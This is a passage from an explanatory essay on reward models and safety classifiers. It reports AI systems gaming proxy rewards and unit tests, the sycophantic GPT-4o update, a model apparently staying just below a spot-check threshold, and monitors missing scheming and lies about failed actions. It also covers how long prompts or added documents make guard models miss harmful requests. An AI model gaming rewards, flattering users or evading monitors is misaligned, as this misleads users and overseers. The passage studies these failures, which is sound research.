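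These are all worst-case results. They show that a disastrous reward model is compatible with the data and the error, but not that training is likely to produce one. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, its first author, Lukas Fluri, writes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. He considers the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

### Robots that learned from good reward models

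The same mismatch has occurred in experiments with ordinary training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated robot tasks, each with a formula for the true reward. They used the formula to label 52,326 pairs of attempts, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a robot on the reward model. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the formula.

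| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the reward model | Success after training on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training had succeeded in teaching the robot to do what the reward model rewarded. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing robot higher than the competent one.

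Nearly all the feeding attempts in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back was almost always an improvement. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. A feeding robot that maximizes this reward moves the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. The test pairs were ranked almost the same way by "close to the mouth" and "as far back as possible", and only the optimized robot reached positions where the two differed.

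Labels with random errors made the robots perform much worse but hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, and in some cases a more accurate reward model produced a worse robot. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed in the reaching task, helped. For the itch-scratching task, the team had to give the reward model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched properly, which meant writing down part of the specification.

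Christiano and colleagues' method partly protects against this by collecting new comparisons while the agent trains, but that can make the reward model look better than it is. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the first agent more practice between rounds of labeling improved that agent but made the frozen reward model worse at training new ones. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to show mostly good running, which left the reward model with few examples of how a beginner runs. These are simple environments, and the researchers caution that the causes may be different in larger ones. Still, an agent's good behavior is weaker evidence for its reward model than it seems, because the agent may never have encountered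 the reward model's mistakes.

### From a peak to a plateau

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Since human labels are expensive, a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which the team used to train smaller reward models. The team then optimized language models against the smaller ones and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

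$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where RL is reinforcement learning and α and β are constants fitted to each curve. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team worked out the first curve from runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

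More recent work gives a better idea of how much the data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in the quality of the answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term with M, moving further from the starting model can't bring any more real improvement. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score did grow roughly with √(ln M), although ln M without the root fitted the smallest reward model almost equally well. This growth is very slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only 41 percent. The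 team also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only human labels can't do so easily, and it has not yet tested the law with human preferences or full training runs.

The gold score does not always fall after its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty and found that the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. But 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in the learned score did not show up in the gold score. The models had still improved overall, but a developer who trusted the learned score would have greatly overestimated by how much.

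What the models learned depended on the reward model. Two reward models, one built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, had the same accuracy on test comparisons, 79.8 percent. In 97 to 100 percent of tests, models trained with the Qwen-based one invented details about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. Models trained with the Llama-based one did this much less, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 to 21 percent before training. They usually explained how to look the answer up instead. This is another case of underdetermination, because optimizing against two reward models with equal test accuracy produced opposite behavior.

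### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

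OpenAI first wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the model learns from several reward signals and that staff decide how much each one counts. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

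OpenAI says that several changes may each have contributed to the shift, including the use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and that the thumbs-up ratings "likely" amplified it. People sometimes describe the ratings as the only cause, but OpenAI's post doesn't report an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

Before OpenAI released the model, the standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers users preferred, so it probably shared the flaw of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. The company's written policy, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a release measured it.

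Learned rewards don't always encourage flattery. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, neither reward model scored answers much higher or lower for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, so this kind of sycophancy hardly changed during training. The gold models did penalize it, but the learned rewards largely failed to reproduce that penalty.

### Hand-coded checks fail as well

A fair comparison also has to examine what happens when models are optimized against written rules. For programming tasks, developers often skip the reward model and use unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with known weaknesses. The models' pass rate on these tests rose to 86 percent. Their pass rate on a complete set peaked at 49 percent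 and then fell to 12 percent, because they had learned to pass the incomplete tests without solving the problems. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the models switched to the remaining ones.

A hand-coded reward can therefore produce the same rise and fall. The fall here is steeper than any in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had chosen tests that were easy to exploit, so the result doesn't show that unit tests are worse than reward models.

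A model trained on written grading criteria can also score higher on those criteria while getting worse on a separate test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment, the gold standard was a separate health test. The score on that test peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the gold-standard score fell 22 points from its peak.

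Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human preferences, AI judges and programmed checks share the weakness of reducing a complicated aim to a simple score. A program that checks only the final answer to a math problem gives the same score to a valid argument and a made-up one that ends in the same number.

On each of three tasks, Tien and colleagues trained the same model once with a learned reward and once with a hand-coded one. The hand-coded reward produced much better results on all three. But it also defined success, so it couldn't be wrong. The result shows what a designer loses by learning a reward that someone could have written correctly, and people mostly use reward models when nobody can write a correct one.

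Wang, Du and colleagues made a more realistic comparison, using three series of public language models trained first on preferences and then on answers a program can check. The use of headings, lists and similar formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in the preference stage and stayed flat in the second. Their Qwen-based reward model also over-rewarded formatting more than any other feature. This suggests that programmed checks are less prone to rewarding style, but the stages also differed in their tasks and came in a fixed order. They also didn't look for the kind of cheating that programmed checks encourage.

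The choice between a test suite and a learned reward model depends on how fully a program can check what the designers want. If a complete test suite exists, it is the better reward, and engineers can read it and fix its loopholes. No test suite can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so a reward model with known faults may be the best option for that task.

### Limiting how far the model drifts

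The KL penalty is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty prevented some of the damage but didn't raise the score at a given distance. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the later fall in the gold score was ten times larger with a weak penalty than with strong ones, though it was small in both cases. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty to their robots' training, performance got even worse because the robots learned to exploit the penalty too.

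Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this approach also leads to overoptimization, and that correcting for answer length didn't fix it.

### Asking several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends training several reward models and combining their scores. Suppose the earlier example had two models, each of which wrongly gives the top score to one in 1,000 answers, at random and independently of the other. If the system uses the lower of the two scores, a bad answer gets the top score only when both models are wrong about it, which happens once in a million answers. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is then bad 0.1 percent of the time. But if both models overrate the same answers,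 the figure is still 63 percent.

McKinney and colleagues tested learned rewards in a simple world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. Single reward models often gave high scores to places in the outer room, which the data barely covered, and many new agents trained on them failed. Every new agent trained on the average of five models did at least as well as the original agent.

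When Wang and colleagues trained a model using the lower score from their Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models, AI judges preferred its answers to the starting model's in 61.4 percent of comparisons, down from 66.6 percent with no remedy. Neither reward model could check facts, so combining them didn't add that ability. A penalty on long answers did slightly worse, at 60.4 percent.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

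Robust optimization treats the learned reward as a clue to the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the two have a correlation of r on the behavior of a reference agent. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the *worst* reward that fits this assumption. After rescaling both rewards to a standard deviation of 1, the agent's true improvement over the reference is at least

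$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where G is the gain in the learned reward and χ² measures how far the agent's behavior has moved from the reference agent's. Suppose G is 1 and χ² is 2. With a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same agent might be worse than the one it replaced.

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on r, which designers have to estimate because they couldn't write down the true reward. The guarantee also covers only behavior that the reference agent sometimes shows. Within these limits, the method had better worst-case results in five test environments than an earlier method that penalizes drift from the reference agent.

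### Fresh labels and spot checks

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labeled the latest answers, a reward model was trained on the labels, and a language model was trained to score well on the reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round. Keeping all the earlier labels worked much better than using only the newest ones, presumably because a reward model trained only on new labels would repeat mistakes that earlier labels had corrected. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may need a different number of rounds.

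Some researchers update the reward model continuously instead. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes adjusting the scores during training based on the internal activity of the model being trained.

Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers with their gold models during training and subtracted points when the learned score was much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20 percent of the answers raised the rate at which judges preferred the trained model from 66.6 to 71.4 percent. Checking 2 percent with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2 percent. Checking suspicious answers instead of random ones worked slightly better than the 20 percent rate and needed fewer checks, but there was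 a faint sign that the model learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check.

Fresh labels and spot checks depend on a judge who rates the new answers correctly. In these simulations the gold model's scores were correct by definition, but real labelers may overrate the same answers that the reward model overrates. If users enjoy flattery, collecting more of their thumbs-up ratings will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward it.

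## Do safety classifiers hold on cases unlike their training data?

The park camera will have to classify cases that its training didn't cover, even though nobody trains vehicles to fool it. For example, the first snow might fall, a school might open across the road, or the town might install a copy of the camera at the hospital gate. These are all distribution shifts, but they cause different kinds of mistakes and need different repairs.

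### Three kinds of shift and a test

Snow introduces *new kinds of input*, such as a van covered in snow. At the school, the *frequencies change*, because the same pushchairs and scooters appear ten times as often. At the hospital gate, the *meaning of the label* changes, so the correct label for an ambulance may be different even though it looks the same as before.

One can tell a specification failure from a prediction error by asking how someone would label the case if they understood the labeling instructions perfectly and knew the relevant facts, but had nothing else to go by. If they would label it correctly, the classifier misapplied a good instruction. If they would have to guess, or would confidently give an answer the designers don't want, the specification is at fault.

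| Shift | Example | Would a perfect reader know? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of input | A van covered in snow | Yes | Prediction error |
| Changed frequencies | Ten times as many pushchairs | Yes, for each picture | Prediction error, possibly with an outdated threshold |
| Changed meaning | An ambulance at the hospital gate | No, the old instructions give the old answer | Specification failure |

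The rows can overlap. A delivery robot is also a new kind of input, and if the instructions don't cover robots, the camera's mistake is a specification failure. In both prediction errors and specification failures, the effective specification differs from the intended one. But more examples can fix a prediction error, while a specification failure needs someone to make a decision.

### The same request in a longer prompt

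Kramár and colleagues trained their small classifiers for Gemini on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In use, people also paste in whole codebases, so the researchers put short harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. They also made harmless prompts of the same kind, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The added code doesn't change the request, so a perfect classifier would give the same verdict with or without it.

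The results depended on how a classifier combined its scores for the individual tokens:

| How the classifier combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
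| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A classifier that averages scores across all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the classifier flags any average above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the classifier catches the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, so the classifier misses it. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because at least one harmless token in 900,000 is quite likely to score high by accident.

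Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The resulting classifier still missed 29 percent of conversations whose harmful purpose emerged over several turns, down from 36 percent before, even though the training data for both classifiers included such conversations. Deliberate attempts to get past a classifier are harder still to handle, and every classifier in the study missed some.

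The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the best score on a separate validation set. Another copy often did much better on the final test. As with the photo models described earlier, the team couldn't tell from the available data which copy had learned the best boundary.

Like length, added documents can make a classifier less reliable. Many chat services look up documents and add them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models, which are language models that serve as safety classifiers, on 6,795 harmful questions with five Wikipedia passages added to each. The passages changed the verdict on 11 percent of the questions on average, with a range of 3 to 24 percent across models. Of the changed verdicts, 72 percent had been correct without the passages. A single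 passage had much of this effect, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts.

A change of format can be worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on records of AI agents using tools. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision, P) with the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches (recall, R):

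$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier's F1 was between 66 and 86 out of 100 on eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, but only 9.8 on the agent records. A version with almost seven times as many parameters scored 8.3 on the same records. Most of the drop is presumably prediction error. But instructions written for chat messages may not specify when a series of tool actions becomes harmful, so even someone who applied them perfectly might have been unsure how to label some of the records.

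### When "haircut" is a financial term

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on harmful requests that use financial, medical or legal jargon. One request was for ways "to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help misleading someone.

WildGuard, a public guard model, had an F1 of 84.4 on specialist prompts. Choi and colleagues' own model had 93.3, or 85.3 when they left the specialist examples out of its training. The improvement is real, but the training and test examples came from the same process, which gave their model an advantage over WildGuard.

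Three older moderation tools, including OpenAI's, scored below 1. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of how badly such tools handle specialized content. The perfect-reader test suggests instead that the tools applied a different specification. They mainly look for things like hate, harassment and sexual content, so a perfect reader of their instructions would also have let the haircut question through, however well it understood finance.

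### Rare in use, common in the test

Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on synthetic exchanges. It caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2 percent of all exchanges correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test exchanges were about weapons, while Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations are rare in real use.

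If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of harmful conversations, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 94.8 percent of harmful conversations but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of its flags will be correct. A small test with no false alarms doesn't rule this out. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

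A perfect reader would have judged all of these conversations correctly, whatever their frequency, so the mistakes are prediction errors. The threshold's trade-off, however, like that of the Gemini error weights, depends on how common harmful requests are. If that rate changes and nobody revisits the threshold, the classifier keeps using one chosen for the old rate.

F1 also depends on the share of cases that are harmful, so comparing F1 scores between datasets can be misleading. A classifier that catches 80 percent of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the others has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the cases are harmful, but 0.71 if a tenth are.

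### One guard model, five taxonomies

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, scored guard models on responses from five public datasets, each with its own taxonomy, or list of harm categories. They also trained a separate model for each dataset. The F1 scores for detecting unsafe responses were:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Model trained for that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
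| WildGuardMix | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| BingoGuard | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Differences in taxonomy don't explain all of the variation in Llama Guard 3's scores, which range from 0.65 to 0.89. WildGuard scores lowest on WildGuardMix, the dataset its own developers made, and so does the model trained specifically for that dataset, so the dataset is evidently difficult or has few unsafe responses. A better guide to how well a classifier transfers is how far it falls behind the specialized models in the last column. Llama Guard 3 is 0.23 behind on Aegis and 0.20 behind on BeaverTails, but only 0.04 behind on WildGuardMix. WildGuard is never more than 0.06 behind, so a learned boundary can hold up rather well across datasets. These gaps still combine differences in definition with differences in style, because the specialized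 models were trained on both.

Two tests that use a dataset of the same name may not measure the same thing. Choi and colleagues tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, the same two guard models that Bei and colleagues tested, on four of these datasets. On three of them, the two papers' scores agree to within one point out of 100. On SafeRLHF, Choi and colleagues report 64 for WildGuard and 45 for Llama Guard 3, while Bei and colleagues report 93 and 89. The two teams presumably used different parts of the dataset or converted its labels differently.

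*FlexGuard* (2026) better isolates the effect of a change in meaning by testing guard models under strict, moderate and loose definitions of unsafe content. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2 percent lower under the loose definition than under the strict one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. A new threshold moves the cutoff but doesn't change how the model ranks prompts from safe to unsafe, and a looser definition may need a different ranking. However, some of the drop may only reflect that fewer prompts count as unsafe under the loose definition.

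In *HierSentNet* (2024), hate-speech models trained on one dataset and tested on another lost 21 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. One model classified 83 of 143 hateful tweets as only offensive and 66 offensive tweets as hateful. Errors in both directions suggest that the two datasets use different criteria for hate speech, rather than one simply being stricter.

Giving a model the official rules doesn't always help it predict moderation decisions. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) studied Reddit, where each community has its own rules. ChatGPT predicted moderators' decisions no better with a community's rules than with only the community's name. The criteria moderators actually used often couldn't be inferred from the more specific rules, so even a perfect reading of those rules wouldn't have been enough.

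### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its error rate near the boundary. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier with written instructions, wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary coding prompts but 14 percent of these look-alikes. A smaller Gemini model flagged 26 percent of the look-alikes. The small classifier that the team selected for further experiments flagged 0.7 percent of the ordinary prompts and 6.7 percent of the look-alikes.

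*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted every harmless request that went unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the chat model refused it. With no safeguard, the chat model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts that the researchers had matched to harmful ones. With a guard model in front of it, 26 went unanswered. The sample is small, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

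Newer guard models do better on the best-known test of this kind, XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a model that hadn't trained on XSTest flagged 4.8 percent of these prompts as harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a faster successor. But XSTest has been public for years, so developers know what kind of prompt to prepare for.

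Most of these false alarms are prediction errors, since anyone who understands the policy knows that stopping a computer program isn't violence. Others result from deliberate choices, such as Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5.

### Do word lists hold up better?

A list of banned words fails predictably when inputs change, which is one clear advantage over a trained classifier. It finds every listed term, however long the text, and misses every term that isn't listed. Researchers seldom score both methods on the same labeled cases, so the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence.

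Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training text. Their trained classifier scored an F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents. Adding a list of dangerous names and terms didn't consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained them. The team didn't score the list alone, because it covers only some of the harms.

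In the same experiment, a larger model with written instructions did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 of 0.96. But when the team used it as a second check on real training data, a language model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of these weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

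Developers can also combine written rules with learned classifiers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* uses a word list to approve about 90 percent of documents with almost no compute, then runs a trained classifier on those with at least two listed terms. The classifier never checks the rest, so a dangerous text in unusual vocabulary passes however good the classifier is.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable kind of written filter. A language model answers ten written questions about a text, such as whether it dehumanizes a protected group, and a small decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. The paper compared this filter with language models trained directly on the labels. It used eight models and three training datasets, and tested each combination on the four datasets not used to train it.

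The checklist kept more of its original score on new datasets, but it usually started from a lower one. Direct training had the higher average score on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of the 24 comparisons, though it could also fail more severely. One large model trained directly scored 0.92 on its training dataset and averaged 0.66 elsewhere, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With the checklist, the same model went from 0.83 to 0.90. The checklist is only partly a written rule, because its decision tree learns from labels which answers matter.

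A trained classifier can also end up working like a word list without anyone intending it. In one dataset that *HierSentNet* examines, 1,944 tweets contain a certain reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group use among themselves). Of these, 1,742 were labeled "offensive" and 202 "hateful". A simple classifier wrongly labeled 9.0 percent of the non-hateful tweets with the slur as hateful, compared with 3.9 percent of those without it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) finds that a modern moderation model assigned largely the same harm categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs. A classifier's dependence on a word is harder to fix than an entry in a word list, because an engineer first has to discover it.

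### What retraining repairs

Retraining works well on gaps that someone has found. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and records of one or several agents, then retrained the small Qwen3Guard model on them. Its F1 on the agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its scores on the ordinary tests hardly changed. Training on the new formats raised F1 to about 47, and the rest of the gain came from methods that taught the model to treat the same case alike in every format. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), a moderation model matched the best ones on an unfamiliar test after training on 10 percent of that test's examples. Learning new cases needn't make a model much worse on old ones, either. When Bei and colleagues added five taxonomies one after another, F1 on the earlier four fell by only 1.6 percent on average.

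Pham and colleagues don't claim that their model can handle new domains, tools or policies, for a reason that applies to retraining generally. New labels help the classifier with the cases they cover and others it treats as similar, but someone has to find its other mistakes before they can be labeled, and rare ones are easy to overlook. If a new format makes up one request in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random requests has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Users may also complain when a harmless question is blocked but won't report getting forbidden help, so retraining based on complaints mostly corrects overcaution.

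A search for gaps in training data can miss some of them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including figures of speech, satire and historical questions, and generates training examples of each. It then discards any prompt that WildGuard labels harmful. This removes harmful prompts, but also harmless ones that WildGuard mislabels, which may be the most useful examples for training a new model.

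A component that detects unfamiliar inputs, which the next section covers, could help people find such gaps sooner. It wouldn't flag an ambulance at the hospital gate, though, if the training pictures were full of ambulances. Retraining can make the camera let ambulances through, but only after someone has told the clerks that ambulances are allowed there.

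## Can an anomaly detector avoid saying what counts as dangerous?

Retraining repairs only the gaps that someone has found. The town could instead train an anomaly detector on an ordinary month of footage and have it flag whatever differs from that. Nobody would then need to think of snow, horses or delivery robots in advance.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue for doing this with language models. They write that defenders must keep extending their catalog of harmful prompts, while attackers need only one new kind. Their detector learned from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, and flags prompts that lie far from their nearest neighbors in that collection. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the offensive posts in one public dataset, it wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75 percent for the best competing method.

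Part of that gap may come from the test. The offensive posts were tweets, whereas the safe prompts were instructions to a chatbot, drawn from the same collections the detector had learned from. A detector that only separated tweets from instructions would have done very well. This can't be the full explanation, because the method also produced far fewer false alarms than older ones on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Still, according to the paper, the approach requires "only a specification of what constitutes safe usage", and the town was hoping to avoid writing such a specification.

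### Which normal, and measured how?

Someone has to choose an anomaly detector's reference data, and that choice defines what counts as normal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test in which a detector was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar, although its reference set contained memos. Its AUROC was 0.326. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar item gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the reference set and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The original detector had correctly scored memos as normal, given its reference set. Similarly, if a delivery van cut through the park every morning of the reference month, the camera will treat the van as normal.

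Someone also has to choose which features to compare. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, used simulated workplace logs to study software that looks for employees who misuse their access. A language model learned from the records of workers with no known misuse, and each new day's anomaly score was how badly the model predicted that day's record. The AUROC for days of misuse was 0.663 when the score counted every field, 0.843 when it counted only the fields about behavior, and 0.464 when it counted only the profile fields, such as the worker's place in the organization and personality scores. The model and its predictions were the same each time, but counting every field made the score partly a measure of who the worker was.

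Even with the data and features fixed, the choice of distance measure affects detection. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones using the same numerical representation. Plain distance from the average safe text gave an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the safe texts spread in each direction, gave 0.944.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) says its method "does not commit to any single definition of safety", but in practice whoever picks the safe examples supplies the definition. The paper also notes that some researchers count any input outside an application's domain as unsafe, even if it is harmless. On that view, a question about soup would count as an unsafe input to a bank's chatbot.

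### Unusual things and dangerous things

An anomaly detector sorts inputs by the rows of this table, but the town cares about the columns:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A pushchair; a request for a cake recipe | The van that cuts through every morning; flattery from a chatbot that has always flattered |
| **Unusual** | A man on stilts; a harmless chat in Swahili | A truck reversing toward the playground; a chatbot that reports a failed action as a success |

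Two of the chatbot cases come from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on about 85,000 labeled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lies about failed actions. The guard model caught 39 percent of these failures on average. Adding two anomaly detectors raised this to 45 percent, a larger gain than from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. For example, the guard model had learned to treat the assistant's commands to other programs as safe because they always succeeded in the training conversations. An anomaly detector flagged an error message because it was new.

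So detectors catch some failures that classifiers miss, though more than half still got through. The researchers set their thresholds using ordinary safe conversations, so the 45 percent doesn't measure false alarms on unusual ones. They tested those separately with harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding such cases to the training data so that they are no longer unusual, but someone first has to decide that the cases are harmless.

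### Unsure, far away, or from elsewhere

Many detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose and look at its confidence or internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) states the assumption behind using confidence, which is that a well-trained network will assign familiar images to a class but give no clear decision on unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole approach is mistaken and that better scoring rules won't fix it.

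When a network that tells cats from dogs is shown an airplane, its confidence depends only on how strongly the picture favors one of the two labels. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, perhaps a pointed shape where the ears would be, the network may confidently label it a cat. A photo of a cat next to a dog is completely familiar, but the network will have low confidence because both labels fit.

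Both mistakes occurred in experiments with networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories. The networks were much less confident on familiar photos that showed several kinds of object, and confidence separated these from unfamiliar photos with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On pictures of striped textures, which the networks had not trained on, confidence did no better than guessing. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

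A language model that classifies how two sentences are related did even worse, accepting over 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets. But one of those datasets is for the same kind of task as the model's own, so accepting its examples may have been harmless.

Measuring distance between internal features has a different problem, which is that a network may learn only the features its training task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs could be detected as new by how far their features were from those of the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had needed only features that separate cats from machines, and dogs share those features with cats.

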